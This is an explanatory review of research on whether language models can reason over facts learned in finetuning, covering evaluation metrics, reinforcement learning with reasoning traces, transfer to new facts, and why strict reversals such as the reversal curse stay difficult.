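Ranking the three answers by F1 gives the reverse of the correct order for latent generalization. The answer "tails, paws, fur" has the highest F1, although it only repeats the documents and contains no implied facts. The answer "lungs, warm blood" contains every implied fact but has the lowest F1.

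F1 is more misleading when the documents state more of the valid answers, because a model can score well without inferring anything. F1 equals 2c / (g + v), where c is the number of correct answers given, g the number of answers given and v the number of valid answers. If the documents state four of five valid answers and the model gives those four, F1 is 8/9, or 0.89. If the only valid answer is implied, a model that misses it scores 0. The proportion of valid answers stated may differ between question types, so an F1 of 0.7 on syllogisms and 0.5 on strict reversals would not necessarily mean that syllogisms were easier. Comparing methods on the same type of question is safer.

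Train recall is the share of stated answers that the model gives, and held-out recall is the share of implied answers. A method that only makes the model better at listing what it has read will raise train recall, and therefore F1, but not held-out recall.

Exact match has the opposite fault and can make a fairly good model look bad. Suppose a model never gives a false answer and has an independent 90% chance of including each of five valid answers. It will produce the complete list only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With four attempts, it has a 97% chance of producing the complete list at least once. A model that is often wrong on a single attempt can therefore have a high Pass@N.

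The same caution applies to the best F1 among N attempts, which Chaudhry and colleagues also report. Picking the best attempt requires the answer key, so someone who asks the model a question once will get single-attempt performance. To make these estimates less noisy, the researchers repeatedly resampled from all the answers they collected.

### Six ways to use the same facts

The experiment compares six arms, meaning versions of the model that get the same facts in different ways:

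- **Finetuning:** knowledge acquisition and nothing else.
- **Finetuning plus reinforcement learning:** knowledge acquisition, then reinforcement learning in which the model answers immediately, without a reasoning trace.
- **Augmentation:** knowledge acquisition on the documents together with further statements that a language model derived from them.
- **Augmentation plus reinforcement learning:** the augmented version, then reinforcement learning without a trace.
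- **In-context learning:** the whole training dataset in the prompt.
- **Reasoning:** knowledge acquisition, bootstrapping on the example traces, and reinforcement learning with a trace.

All six start from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every finetuned version used the same precaution against forgetting. The same teacher wrote both the example traces and the augmented statements, so neither method could do better just by having a better teacher.

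The comparison includes reinforcement learning without a reasoning trace because earlier research had found that reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate about facts even if it doesn't reason. If only the reasoning arm had this training, it could do better for reasons unrelated to its traces. For the arms without traces, the reward encouraged the model to give all the valid answers to each training question.

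Under the new scoring, finetuning alone did poorly, as did finetuning on the augmented data, but reinforcement learning without a trace improved both substantially. So part of what looked like a failure to use the facts was probably a failure to write complete lists, which the model could learn with practice. Chaudhry and colleagues use the improved versions of both models in their main comparison. If they had compared the reasoning model with plain finetuning, they would have attributed some of this improvement to its traces.

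The closest comparison is between the reasoning arm and the arm with finetuning plus reinforcement learning. Both were trained on the same documents and had reinforcement learning on questions about them, but the reasoning arm also writes a trace and had the bootstrapping stage. Gemini 2.5 Flash could already write reasoning traces, but no arm has the finetuned model write them without further training. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of bootstrapping, reinforcement learning and traces, and cannot separate their individual effects.

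Chaudhry and colleagues may also have used a weaker form of augmentation than they could have. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues found that augmented data worked better when they split each document into single sentences and trained on each sentence separately. They suggest that when a document states a fact several times, the first statement makes the later ones easy to predict, so the model learns little from them. Chaudhry and colleagues don't mention splitting their documents. If they didn't, doing so might have narrowed the gap.

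Finetuned models are compared with in-context learning, which does not score perfectly itself. The prompt was long and full of invented words, both of which had caused problems in the 2025 experiments. A finetuned model that matches in-context learning here may therefore still make many mistakes.

### Where the traces helped

Chaudhry and colleagues present their scores in charts and give no F1 values in the text. The text gives the order of the methods for several types of question, but not the size of the differences.

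The reasoning model did much better than augmentation plus reinforcement learning on syllogisms, non-strict reversals and category as subject. On syllogisms, it did about as well as in-context learning, even though it had to recall the facts from its weights while the in-context model had every document in its context. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to chain facts in its reasoning traces.

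The explanation predicts a gain on exactly these three types. The result on category as subject is the most informative, because association can't help much there. Still, the pattern of scores is indirect evidence, because a model could reach the same answers with traces that don't state the intermediate facts correctly.

Augmentation is supposed to write the implied facts into the training data, so its much worse performance may be surprising. In the 2025 study, finetuning on augmented data often did better than even in-context learning, but that study used multiple-choice scoring and a different version of the benchmark, so the two results are hard to compare. Augmentation may also have done worse because it missed some of the implied facts. The language model that writes the augmented statements can derive a reversal from one sentence, but to derive a syllogism it must find a second fact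 elsewhere in thousands of documents, and it must do this for every pair of facts that could come up in the test. The reasoning model has to find only the facts that the current question requires.

On strict reversals, however, augmentation did better than both finetuning and reasoning. Chaudhry and colleagues think this is probably because the augmented data contained exact copies of the test questions. If a document states that eagles are a type of bird, an obvious statement to derive is that birds include eagles. For a model trained on that derived sentence, "What do birds include?" is no longer a reversal, because the model can recall the answer in the direction it learned it.

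This fits the experiments of Coda-Forno and colleagues, in which models could reverse a fact only if training had made them predict the answer. The sentence "birds include eagles" trains the model to predict "eagles" after "birds", whereas "eagles" comes first in the original sentence.

"Held-out" means that an answer is missing from the original documents, but some of the held-out answers were in the augmentation arm's training data. The arm's success on strict reversals therefore doesn't meet the definition of latent generalization. Augmentation can still be useful to someone who only wants a model to answer reversed questions about a known set of facts and doesn't care whether it infers the answers or remembers them. But the score is weak evidence of how the model would handle a fact that nobody had reversed for it.

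The charts' caption describes the improvement from reasoning as consistent across the held-out questions, but the text makes an exception for strict reversals. The more careful conclusion is that reasoning did best where facts could be chained, but not on strict reversals. The text doesn't discuss category as target separately. The explanation predicts a weak result there too, since the model again has to produce a name that no chain of facts leads to.

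A model can easily earn a good F1 score by listing memorized answers, so F1 alone would be weak evidence for these conclusions. Chaudhry and colleagues also plot the other measures, including held-out recall, and report that they support similar conclusions. This makes it unlikely that the reasoning model scored higher just by listing more of the stated facts.

When the researchers counted only the best of several attempts, the reasoning model did better than the other finetuned models, gained more from extra attempts than they did, and often matched in-context learning. This may be because a model that writes a trace can recall different facts each time, so it has more ways to arrive at a different list than a model that answers immediately.

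### How far to trust the in-distribution result

Chaudhry and colleagues don't state how many test questions of each type they used or whether they repeated the training. Sampling many answers from one trained model reduces the noise in that model's score, but it doesn't measure how much the score would change if they trained the model again from the start. With reinforcement learning, that change can be noticeable. Large differences, such as the one between reasoning and augmentation on chained facts, are less likely to be due to chance than small ones.

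A more specific problem is that the reasoning model may have written some of the test answers in its own traces during training. The researchers kept the test questions out of the finetuning and reinforcement learning data, but they could not control what the model wrote while thinking about other questions. Suppose a training question asks which animals have fur. While working through the candidates, the model writes that dogs are mammals, that mammals are warm-blooded, and that dogs are therefore warm-blooded. If its final answer is correct, the reward reinforces the whole trace, including the statement about warm blood. A later test question may ask what property dogs have, and the model could then recall the answer instead of deriving it.

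In that case, the first derivation would still have been a real inference. But by the time of the test, the fact would be in the weights, much as it would be after augmentation, except that the model wrote the extra statement itself. The effect could be small, because each training question involves only a few facts and a trace can also reinforce false statements. However, there were nearly three training questions per category, and a model that guesses and checks may mention many categories in every trace.

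To reduce this risk for their second knowledge structure, Chaudhry and colleagues started the questions about each structure with a different phrase, so that the model would think only about entities from the structure it was being asked about. This keeps the second structure's facts out of the traces that reinforcement learning rewards, but not the first structure's implied facts. The in-distribution scores may therefore reflect both answers that the model works out during the test and answers that it worked out during training and now remembers.

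## Do the gains carry over to facts that had no reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning could have improved Gemini's answers about the first knowledge structure in two ways. It could have taught the model more about those facts, for example by making it more likely to recall that gruds are a type of abme. Or it could have taught the model a way to use whatever facts it has, such as moving from a category to its parent and recalling what is true of the parent. The correctness reward reinforces the particular fact and the general step together. Either change would raise scores on new questions about the same facts, so in-distribution scores aren't enough to distinguish them.

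If the gains are limited to the facts covered by the reinforcement learning, anyone who adds new documents has to write questions with known answers about them and repeat the reinforcement learning. If the model has learned a general way to use facts, it could also use documents for which nobody has written questions.

### The second knowledge structure

Chaudhry and colleagues tested this with the second set of 7,140 documents, which Gemini was trained on only during knowledge acquisition. The augmented statements, example traces and reinforcement learning questions all came from the first structure, so an improvement on questions about the second set is an out-of-distribution gain.

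The second structure has the same depth and branching as the first, but every category has a new name. Five of the seven categories in each tree also have a different kind of property, such as an ability instead of an attribute. To use a familiar example, the first structure might state that birds have wings, while the second states that the category in the same place can fly. Lower categories inherit these properties, so answers about them change too. A model that had only memorized what kind of property to expect at each place in the tree would often be wrong.

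Suppose reinforcement learning raises the score by s because the model knows the practiced facts better, and by u because it has become better at using facts in general. The in-distribution gain is then s + u, and the out-of-distribution gain is u. If these are about equal, s must be close to zero. This assumes that the two effects add and that the structures are equally difficult. Equal difficulty is plausible because the structures have the same tree shape, but if the second structure is easier, s could appear smaller than it is.

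### What carried over and what did not

The reasoning model did roughly as well on the second structure as on the first. Its advantage over the other finetuned models was again clearest on questions that require chaining several facts. It stayed well below the in-context arm on strict reversals.

This result also makes the in-distribution scores easier to trust. The reasoning model may have memorized some of the first structure's test answers from its own training traces, but the second structure did not appear in those traces because its opening phrases were different. If memorized answers had made up much of the in-distribution score, we would expect a clearly lower score on the second structure, but there was no clear drop.

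On the second structure, augmentation plus reinforcement learning did no measurably better than finetuning plus reinforcement learning, and allowing more attempts per question did not help. The augmented model had been trained on derived statements about the old categories but none about the new ones, and the statements it had seen apparently did not make up for the missing ones. Similarly, Berglund and colleagues found that showing models facts about some celebrities in both orders did not help them reverse facts about other celebrities.

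Chaudhry and colleagues never augmented the documents for the second structure, so augmentation could still help there. Someone who wants a model to use new documents would naturally augment them. Judging by the first structure, the model would then do better than the reasoning model on strict reversals and worse on chained facts. The experiment shows that the benefit of augmentation did not spread beyond the augmented facts, but it doesn't compare the best that each method could do with new facts.

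Gemini also learned both structures before reinforcement learning began, so the result doesn't show whether a model that has already learned to reason over its facts could later learn new documents and reason over those. The extra finetuning might make the model less likely to write long traces, since finetuning on new facts made small models' responses much shorter in *InstructReplay*. A developer who updates a model every month would need it to keep its reasoning skill after each update.

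### How new are the new facts?

The second structure has different names and some different properties, but it otherwise closely resembles the first, including in the style of the articles and the form of the test questions.

A fairly narrow routine could succeed on both. For any question about a category's properties, the model could recall the category's own properties, then those of its parent, then those of the parent's parent, and list them all. The model would really be using in-weights facts, and the routine would work with any names. But it relies on the rule that categories inherit everything from their parents. The same routine would fail on the married couples in the experiments of Balesni and colleagues. Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing, but it doesn't follow that Russ was born there. The routine would also give false answers about flightless birds. The scores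 can't show whether the model has learned this routine or a broader ability to work out which facts matter and how they combine.

"Out-of-distribution" can therefore mean many degrees of novelty. Suppose a model has had reinforcement learning on the question "What property do gruds have?" We can make the test progressively less familiar:

| What is new | Example of a test | Did Chaudhry and colleagues test it? |
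|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Name a property of gruds." | Yes, in the first structure |
| Question | "What do abmes include?" | Yes, in the first structure |
| Entity | The same question about a category that had no reinforcement learning | Yes, in the second structure |
| Relation | "What can they do?", after training only on what things have | Partly, in the second structure |
| Structure | A deeper tree, or a family network instead of a tree | No |
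| Domain | Questions about medical records or a company's contracts | No |

The rows form a rough progression, but a test can skip steps, for example by asking about a new domain with familiar relations. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses three levels: familiar sequences of relations, new sequences of familiar relations, and relations missing from the training questions.

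The second structure clearly covers new entities, but it only partly covers new relations. Even if an ability is new for birds, other categories in the first structure might already have had abilities, so the relation may not be new to the training as a whole.

### New names and new relations

Invented names make little difference when the facts are in the prompt. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026), 11 open models with 600 million to 70 billion parameters read two relationships among three entities and answered a question about a relationship that followed from them. The larger models answered reliably in most settings and did as well with invented names as with familiar ones.

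When facts are stored in the model's weights, a change of names is harder to handle because the model has to recall different facts for each entity. Reinforcement learning may have improved its recall only for the entities it practiced on, so the result on the second structure is informative even though the trees have the same shape.

No direct replication of that result seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest independent evidence concerns facts from pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) took trivia questions about real people, places and works, and counted how often each question's subject and answer occur close together in a large public collection of pretraining text. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 731 questions whose subject and answer never occur together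 there, so the model had probably never learned the facts. They tested it on 208 questions whose subject and answer occur together more than 100 times, so the model had probably read the facts often. Before the reinforcement learning, the model had failed three times on every question in both groups.

The two groups also involved different relations. The training questions asked for directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, while the test questions asked for composers, parents, capitals and several other relations. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, or 21 correct answers. After supervised finetuning on the same training questions, the model answered only two correctly. A larger Qwen model reached 7.05% with reinforcement learning and 0.64% with supervised finetuning.

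The training questions contained none of the tested facts, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model became better at reaching facts it already had. A few of the 21 answers may be luck, since a model that fails three times can succeed on the fourth attempt, but the low score after supervised finetuning suggests that luck played a small part. A more serious possibility is that the model learned to name more candidates, because the reward accepted any response that contained a correct answer. The relations were also less different than they sound, since 100 of the 208 test questions asked for a composer, which is similar to asking for an author or a director. Every test question asked for a single fact, so the gain was in recall, not chaining.

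Better evidence on reasoning with new relations comes from problems that give the facts in the prompt. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on logic problems that left out some relation words, then measured how consistently the model answered equivalent forms of the same problem. Supervised finetuning brought perfect accuracy on the practiced relations, but consistency on the unpracticed pair "front" and "behind" stayed between 56.6% and 58.3%, compared with 57.3% before training. Reinforcement learning raised average consistency on twelve unpracticed relations from 60.0% to 83.5%. That figure comes from the better of two training runs, and the two methods used different data and amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is better in general. But the result does show that what a model learns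 through reinforcement learning can carry over to relation words it never practiced.

### New structures and new domains

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested the most distant transfer. They used reinforcement learning to train small models on questions about invented worlds, then tested them on questions about the real one. Unlike the second-structure experiment, though, theirs put the facts in the prompt in both training and testing, so the models never had to recall them from their weights.

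One of the four training datasets was PhantomWiki, which generates worlds of 25 invented people and writes an article about each person. A question might ask for the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching, and the prompt included all 25 articles. The other datasets contained arithmetic word problems, family trees in which the model had to name how two people were related, and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Each dataset supplied 10,000 training questions. The reward depended only on the final answer, and for PhantomWiki questions, which can have several correct answers, it was the F1 score.

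Kabra and colleagues tested the models on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. One of these, HotpotQA, requires the model to combine information from two Wikipedia paragraphs in a prompt that also contains irrelevant ones. Training on the artificial datasets improved performance on all five benchmarks. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, training on PhantomWiki raised F1 by between 56% and 131%. Training it on word problems raised its F1 on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.48, although arithmetic and Wikipedia questions have little in common apart from the need to work in steps.

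The improvement also carried over to new PhantomWiki worlds and to questions with more steps than any in training. As training went on, the models' traces on real questions contained more of the correct intermediate answers, although the reward did not depend on them. Supervised finetuning on worked solutions to the word problems had a much narrower effect. After this finetuning, Qwen3-0.6B solved 77% of new word problems, compared with 65% after reinforcement learning, but its F1 on HotpotQA rose only to 0.40.

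Some of the transfer may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. Kabra and colleagues also trained models with a reward for putting the answer between the required markers, whether or not it was correct. This reward alone raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-1.5B on HotpotQA from 0.02 to 0.43, so the model's original score mostly reflected a failure to follow the format. Kabra and colleagues argue that the Qwen3 models already used the format correctly, so all of their improvement must come from combining facts better. This argument is convincing for Qwen3-0.6B, whose F1 on HotpotQA rose only from 0.36 to 0.38 with the format reward. For Qwen3-1.7B, the format reward raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.64, while training on word problems raised it to 0.67. More than half of that gain could have come from the format, though the margin of error is too large to be sure.

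The smallest models also benefited most. A large model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash may already be good at combining facts in its prompt, and so have less to gain from this part of the training. Training on real multi-hop questions worked better than training on artificial ones, so familiarity with the domain still mattered.

A model may also need some exposure to a domain before reinforcement learning can help there. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to a new kind of context only if pretraining had included some examples of it, though 1% of the data was enough. Gemini had such exposure to the second structure, because it was trained on all of the documents and some sample questions during knowledge acquisition. Training a model on documents from a new domain might provide this exposure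 in the same way.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested recall from the weights on new entities, and Kabra and colleagues tested new structures and domains without recall. These results make it plausible that a model could reason over finetuned facts in an unfamiliar domain, but recall may be the harder part. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) gives some reason for caution. Supervised finetuning on multi-hop questions improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by 16% to 18% on a test in the style of CUAD, a collection of legal contracts. On general-knowledge questions without supporting documents, F1 rose only from 23.0% to 23.6% on HotpotQA and from 13.1% to 13.7% on MuSiQue, another multi-hop benchmark. The paper attributes most of the gain on the contract test to the model learning the expected style of answers and citations.

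Reinforcement learning may transfer better than that, since supervised finetuning also transferred poorly in Kabra and colleagues' experiments. The model that Ma and Hewitt trained on TriviaQA also improved by 0.6% to 4.2% on four other question sets. But those were also general-knowledge questions about facts from pretraining, and going from TriviaQA to them is a much smaller step than going from renamed animals to medical records.

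## Why do pure reversals remain difficult?

The reasoning model was weakest on strict reversals in both knowledge structures. To study these reversals on their own, Chaudhry and colleagues repeated the training with the invented celebrities from the reversal curse experiment. Each celebrity has only a name and a description, which Berglund and colleagues paired at random. For example, nothing about the name Dominic Mullins suggests that he is a free-diver. If the documents always give his name first, there are no other facts the model could use to reason from the description back to his name.

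### The celebrity experiment

Of the 120 celebrities, the documents describe 30 in both orders, 30 with the description always first, and 60 with the name always first. Reinforcement learning used questions about 30 of those 60, and the test used questions about the other 30. In the test, the model gets a description and has to reply with exactly the right name. The researchers worded each question in several ways and averaged the scores.

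The experiment on pure reversals compared finetuning alone, the reasoning model, and in-context learning with all the documents in the prompt. It left out augmentation because adding reversed statements would have put the test answers into the training data.

Finetuning alone failed completely, even with up to 16 attempts per question. Naming one of the 120 celebrities at random would have done better, giving at least one correct answer in 16 attempts about 12.5% of the time (1 − (119/120)¹⁶). So the finetuned model apparently kept repeating the same wrong answers, probably names it had learned to write after a description. Lampinen and colleagues had found the same behavior in 2025. Chaudhry and colleagues had also trained the model to output random names, but those examples contained no descriptions, which may be why they didn't change this behavior.

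The reasoning model did better than that but stayed below in-context learning. Its accuracy on a single attempt was low and rose with more attempts. The scores appear only in a chart, and each of the 30 test names is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The experiment also didn't include a model trained with reinforcement learning but without reasoning traces. Such a model might have learned to spread its guesses over more names, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the traces.

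Another concern is that the model may have written about the test celebrities while answering reinforcement learning questions, since Chaudhry and colleagues didn't use separate opening phrases as a precaution here. Most of these statements would put the name before the description, which gives the model practice at recalling facts forwards but doesn't store the reversal. The model can also put the description first in a trace, for example by asking who composed an underwater symphony and then naming the composer. If the reward reinforced that trace, the model would learn the reversed fact.

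Chaudhry and colleagues believe that this played no role, because the single-attempt score was very close to the score for strict reversals on the second knowledge structure, where the precaution was in place. This is only mildly reassuring, since the two tests have different numbers of possible answers and are scored differently, and the scores could be close by coincidence.

### How the model found Dominic Mullins

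Chaudhry and colleagues published one successful trace in full. The question describes a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken and asks for the person's name. The model restates the question, names Cassidy Hammond, recalls that Hammond designed a floating city, and rejects the name because an architect isn't a diver. It rejects Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, and Maxwell Alderwood, a novelist, in the same way. Dominic Mullins is the 23rd name it tries, and the description it recalls for that name matches the question.

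In the reasoning trace, the model searches for the name instead of recalling it directly from the description. It comes up with a candidate name without using the description, recalls what it knows about that person, and compares this with the description in the question. The comparison is easy because both descriptions are now in the context. For a celebrity whose documents put the name first, this recall runs in the same direction as training.

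The search can succeed only if the model generates the right name. The random-name examples were meant to ensure this, but there were only 120 of them, each with a name drawn at random from the 120 names. If the researchers drew the names only once, each name had a 37% chance of never being drawn ((119/120)¹²⁰). About 44 names would be missing from these examples, including about 11 of the 30 in the test. The model could still generate those names, since they appeared in the documents, but perhaps less readily. Extra attempts help very little if the model almost never generates the right name.

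The trace also shows that the model's recall is unreliable. The model credits two people with the same mystery series and two others with discovering the same ancient city, although each description belongs to only one celebrity, so at least two of these attributions must be false. It also attributes someone else's restaurant chain to Kyle Northwood, but then corrects the mistake.

Chaudhry and colleagues describe the model as stopping once it finds a match, but in this trace it keeps searching after finding Mullins. It checks five new people, including another record-breaking free-diver, Theodore Sterling, before settling on Mullins. The teacher's instructions had recommended occasional extra checks of this kind.

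### What a small error rate costs

A model that tries many names has many chances to accept a wrong one. Suppose it tries 120 names in random order, without repeating any, and stops at the first one it accepts. It accepts the right name 90% of the time and any given wrong name 2% of the time. These invented rates describe a model that is fairly good at checking.

If the right name is in position k, the model must first reject k − 1 wrong names, which happens with probability 0.98^(k−1). It must then accept the right one, which has probability 0.9. Since the right name is equally likely to be in any position, we average over all 120:

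accuracy = (0.9 / 120) × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + ... + 0.98¹¹⁹)

The sum in brackets is (1 − 0.98¹²⁰) / 0.02, or about 45.6, so accuracy is about 34%. If the model never accepted a wrong name, accuracy would be 90%. In 62% of searches, the model accepts a wrong name and stops before reaching the right one, which accounts for most of its errors.

| Chance of accepting a given wrong name | Chance of reaching the right name | Accuracy |
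|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 85% |
| 0.5% | 75% | 68% |
| 1% | 58% | 53% |
| 2% | 38% | 34% |
| 5% | 17% | 15% |

Checking more names after finding a match doesn't improve accuracy by itself. If the model checks all 120 names and then picks at random among those it accepted, its accuracy is still 34%, because the first accepted name in a random order is already a random choice among the accepted names.

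A second check of each accepted name would help much more. If the two checks made independent errors, a wrong name would pass both only 0.04% of the time and the right name 81% of the time, and accuracy would rise to 79%. However, both checks would rely on the same weights, so a model that gets a fact about a person wrong in the first check may well do so again in the second.

A false memory causes a false match only when the model gives a person the description in the question. This would rarely happen if the model chose wrong descriptions at random, but that description is already in the context, which makes the model more likely to repeat it.

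For example, Lin and colleagues asked a finetuned Llama model with 13 billion parameters which of four people had composed the world's first underwater symphony, and told it to write down the most relevant fact first. The documents credited Uriah Hawthorne, but the model wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, and chose him. It had attached the description in the question to the wrong name, then based its answer on that statement as if it were a recalled fact.

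Hawthorne's documents put the description first, so the model had not learned to recall the description from his name. When Lin and colleagues asked their six models to describe people whose documents put the description first, the answers contained 5% to 11% of the right words, compared with at least 91% for people whose documents put the name first.

In Chaudhry and colleagues' data, 30 of the 120 celebrities appear only with the description first. To check one of them as a candidate, the model has to go from name to description, the reverse of the order in training. In the calculation above, accuracy would still be about 34% if the model accepted each of these 30 names 8% of the time and never accepted any other wrong name. A few people whom the model can't match to their descriptions could therefore account for most of the lost accuracy.

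### When the list is too long to search

The number of candidate names matters as much as the error rate. If there were 1,000 names instead of 120, with the same 2% chance of a false match, accuracy would fall from 34% to 4.5%.

The 2023 part of *Physics of Language Models* used a far longer list, with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's name. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li pretrained small models on these biographies, then trained them to identify half of the people from their attributes and tested them on the other half. Even when a question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name, accuracy was close to zero.

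More varied text did not help, even five versions of every biography with the sentences shuffled and the full name repeated in each. Larger models and 50 times as many people did not help either. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some of the attributes before the name.

The same kind of model could use its knowledge well when forward recall was enough. In one task, a model had to say which of two people had studied the luckier subject, according to an invented ranking of 100 subjects. It was right 53.9% of the time when it answered directly, little better than guessing, and 99.6% of the time when it first wrote down what each person had studied.

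Chaudhry and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments as evidence that models can't do inverse search even with a chain of thought. But Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models to answer the inverse questions directly, without a chain of thought. Their experiments show that inversion fails without a search, but don't test whether models could succeed by generating candidate answers and verifying each one.

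With 100,000 people, though, a full search is hardly practical. At about 20 words per candidate, the trace would be two million words long. Even if the model accepted a wrong name only once in 10,000 checks, its accuracy would be about 9%.

A model doesn't need a long search if it has some kind of index. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4, given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. Yet it could often find the previous verse of the Bible with a chain of thought in which it recalled the number of the verse it had been given, subtracted one, and recalled the verse with that number.

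This works because online copies of the Bible sometimes put the number before the verse and sometimes after it, so the model has learned to go both from a verse to its number and from a number to its verse. Sentences in a novel and the invented celebrities have no such numbers.

### Recognizing an answer without being able to produce it

Some evidence suggests that reversed facts are easier to reach than the celebrity experiment implies. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the beginning of the original passage and had it supply the missing part. They also asked direct and reverse questions about each fact without the passage. The answer to a direct question was whatever the passage mentioned second, and the answer to a reverse question was whatever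 it mentioned first. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered correctly in both directions and in two wordings of each question.

The strongest models, including GPT-5, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones. But when the same questions came with four possible answers, none of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions, and nine did better.

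Thinking then raised GPT-5's score by 12 percentage points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which narrowed the remaining gap from 9 points to 2. Models built for thinking also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall without thinking, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models link the two halves of a fact in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one direction. The multiple-choice result doesn't prove this, because a model can answer those questions using only forward recall. When a question lists four names, the model can recall what it knows about each name and compare it with the question. This is generate-and-verify with the candidates already supplied.

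Experiments by Lin and colleagues support this reading. They gave four finetuned models a celebrity's description and four names, and asked for the most relevant fact before the answer. When the documents had put the name first, the fact the models wrote had a name as its subject 82% to 97% of the time. The models were starting from the options, even though the question was about the description. This also explains why they did little better than guessing on celebrities whose documents put the description first, since starting from a name did not help there.

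A model can also do well with four options and badly with 120. Suppose a model accepts the right name 90% of the time and a wrong one 16% of the time. By the earlier calculation, it would score about 71% with four names, which is within the range Lin and colleagues found. With 120 names, it would score about 5%.

The gains from thinking are harder to explain away because those questions were not multiple choice. But questions about Wikipedia facts are rarely strict reversals. "Reverse" here means only that the question reverses the order in which one particular passage states the fact, and a model may have read the same fact in the question's order on another page.

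Natural facts also come with related facts that can narrow a search. One of Calderon and colleagues' questions asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of a group called Friends Again. A model could recall who those members were and what they did next, and so reach the answer, Love and Money, by a chain of forward steps. The question about the Kraken has no such related facts, because its dataset pairs names and descriptions at random.

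The recovery rate of 40% to 65% covers both directions, since a fact could count as unknown if the model failed a direct question. It therefore isn't a success rate for reversals either. It does show that thinking can help a model recall facts it has stored, and the checks in the celebrity trace also depend on this.

### Is the reverse stored at all?

Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that pure reversals are difficult because models store facts as a rigid set of keys and values, in which a key retrieves its value but a value does not retrieve its key. Similarly, a printed phone book lets you look up a number quickly if you know the name, but if you only have the number, you have to read through the book to find the name. The model did roughly this to find Dominic Mullins.

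Training a model to predict the next word would naturally produce such a memory. When the model learns to write about the Kraken after the name Dominic Mullins, training changes the weights that lead from the name to the description. Different weights lead from the description to the name, and they don't have to change. If the document is in the prompt, the model doesn't need those weights, because it can find the description in the text and read the name beside it. This may be why in-context learning does so much better.

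The hidden-word training that Coda-Forno and colleagues studied improves reversals. It gave a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model 45.0% accuracy on reversed celebrity questions, and BERT-Large, an older and smaller model that reads text in both directions at once, reached 86.4%. But the two directions of a fact still looked like separate memories, so even successful training may give the model a second memory instead of teaching it to reverse the first.

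This could explain why the results were encouraging on Wikipedia but poor on celebrities. If pretraining text contained a fact in both orders, the model may have stored both, and thinking can help it find the version it needs. The documents about the test celebrities contain only one order, so the model has no reversed version to find. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), which mainly concerns models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, makes a similar distinction. Reasoning can help a model use information that is already available, but it doesn't guarantee that a reversed question will retrieve a fact from the weights.

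The limit may not be permanent, even for ordinary language models. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the mix of finetuning data and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversals from almost zero to 50%. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can overcome the reversal curse with their data. The failure therefore depends on the training data as well as the architecture and training objective that Chaudhry and colleagues blame.

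Better finetuning might also make the search easier. A model with even a weak link from descriptions to names could try the likeliest names first. If the right name were always among the first ten candidates, in a random position, accuracy in the calculation above would rise from 34% to 82%, even if the model got no better at checking names. None of these studies tested that combination.

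## Is it the reasoning or the reinforcement learning that helps?

The reasoning model that Chaudhry and colleagues trained differs from a plainly finetuned one in two ways. It writes a trace before answering, and it has had reinforcement learning on questions about the facts. Either difference could explain its better scores. To separate them, we can compare four versions of the same model:

| | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
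|---|---|---|
| No trace | Plain finetuning | Reward only |
| Trace | Trace only | Trace and reward |

The full method's gain over plain finetuning is the gain from reinforcement learning without a trace (plain finetuning to reward only) plus the gain from adding the trace (reward only to trace and reward). Chaudhry and colleagues tested every version except trace only, and their full method also includes bootstrapping.

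### Reinforcement learning without a trace

Reinforcement learning without a reasoning trace substantially raised the scores of both the finetuned and the augmented Gemini. The fair baseline for the reasoning model is therefore a model trained with reinforcement learning but without a reasoning trace.

The chart of this improvement shows F1 and train recall but not held-out recall, so this step may have had little to do with implied facts.

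Practice with a type of question can greatly improve recall even without a reward. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught two copies of a small model the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy saw each fact only as a statement, while the other also saw it in four other forms, such as a question with its answer. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from the same statements.

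Afterwards, both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for nearly every new country. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen, the first copy was right 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%. Training the first copy on the new facts for four times as long made no difference. The benefit didn't depend on learning true facts. In another run, the early practice paired every country with the wrong capital, and accuracy on two unfamiliar forms still averaged 68%, compared with 1% after practice on statements alone.

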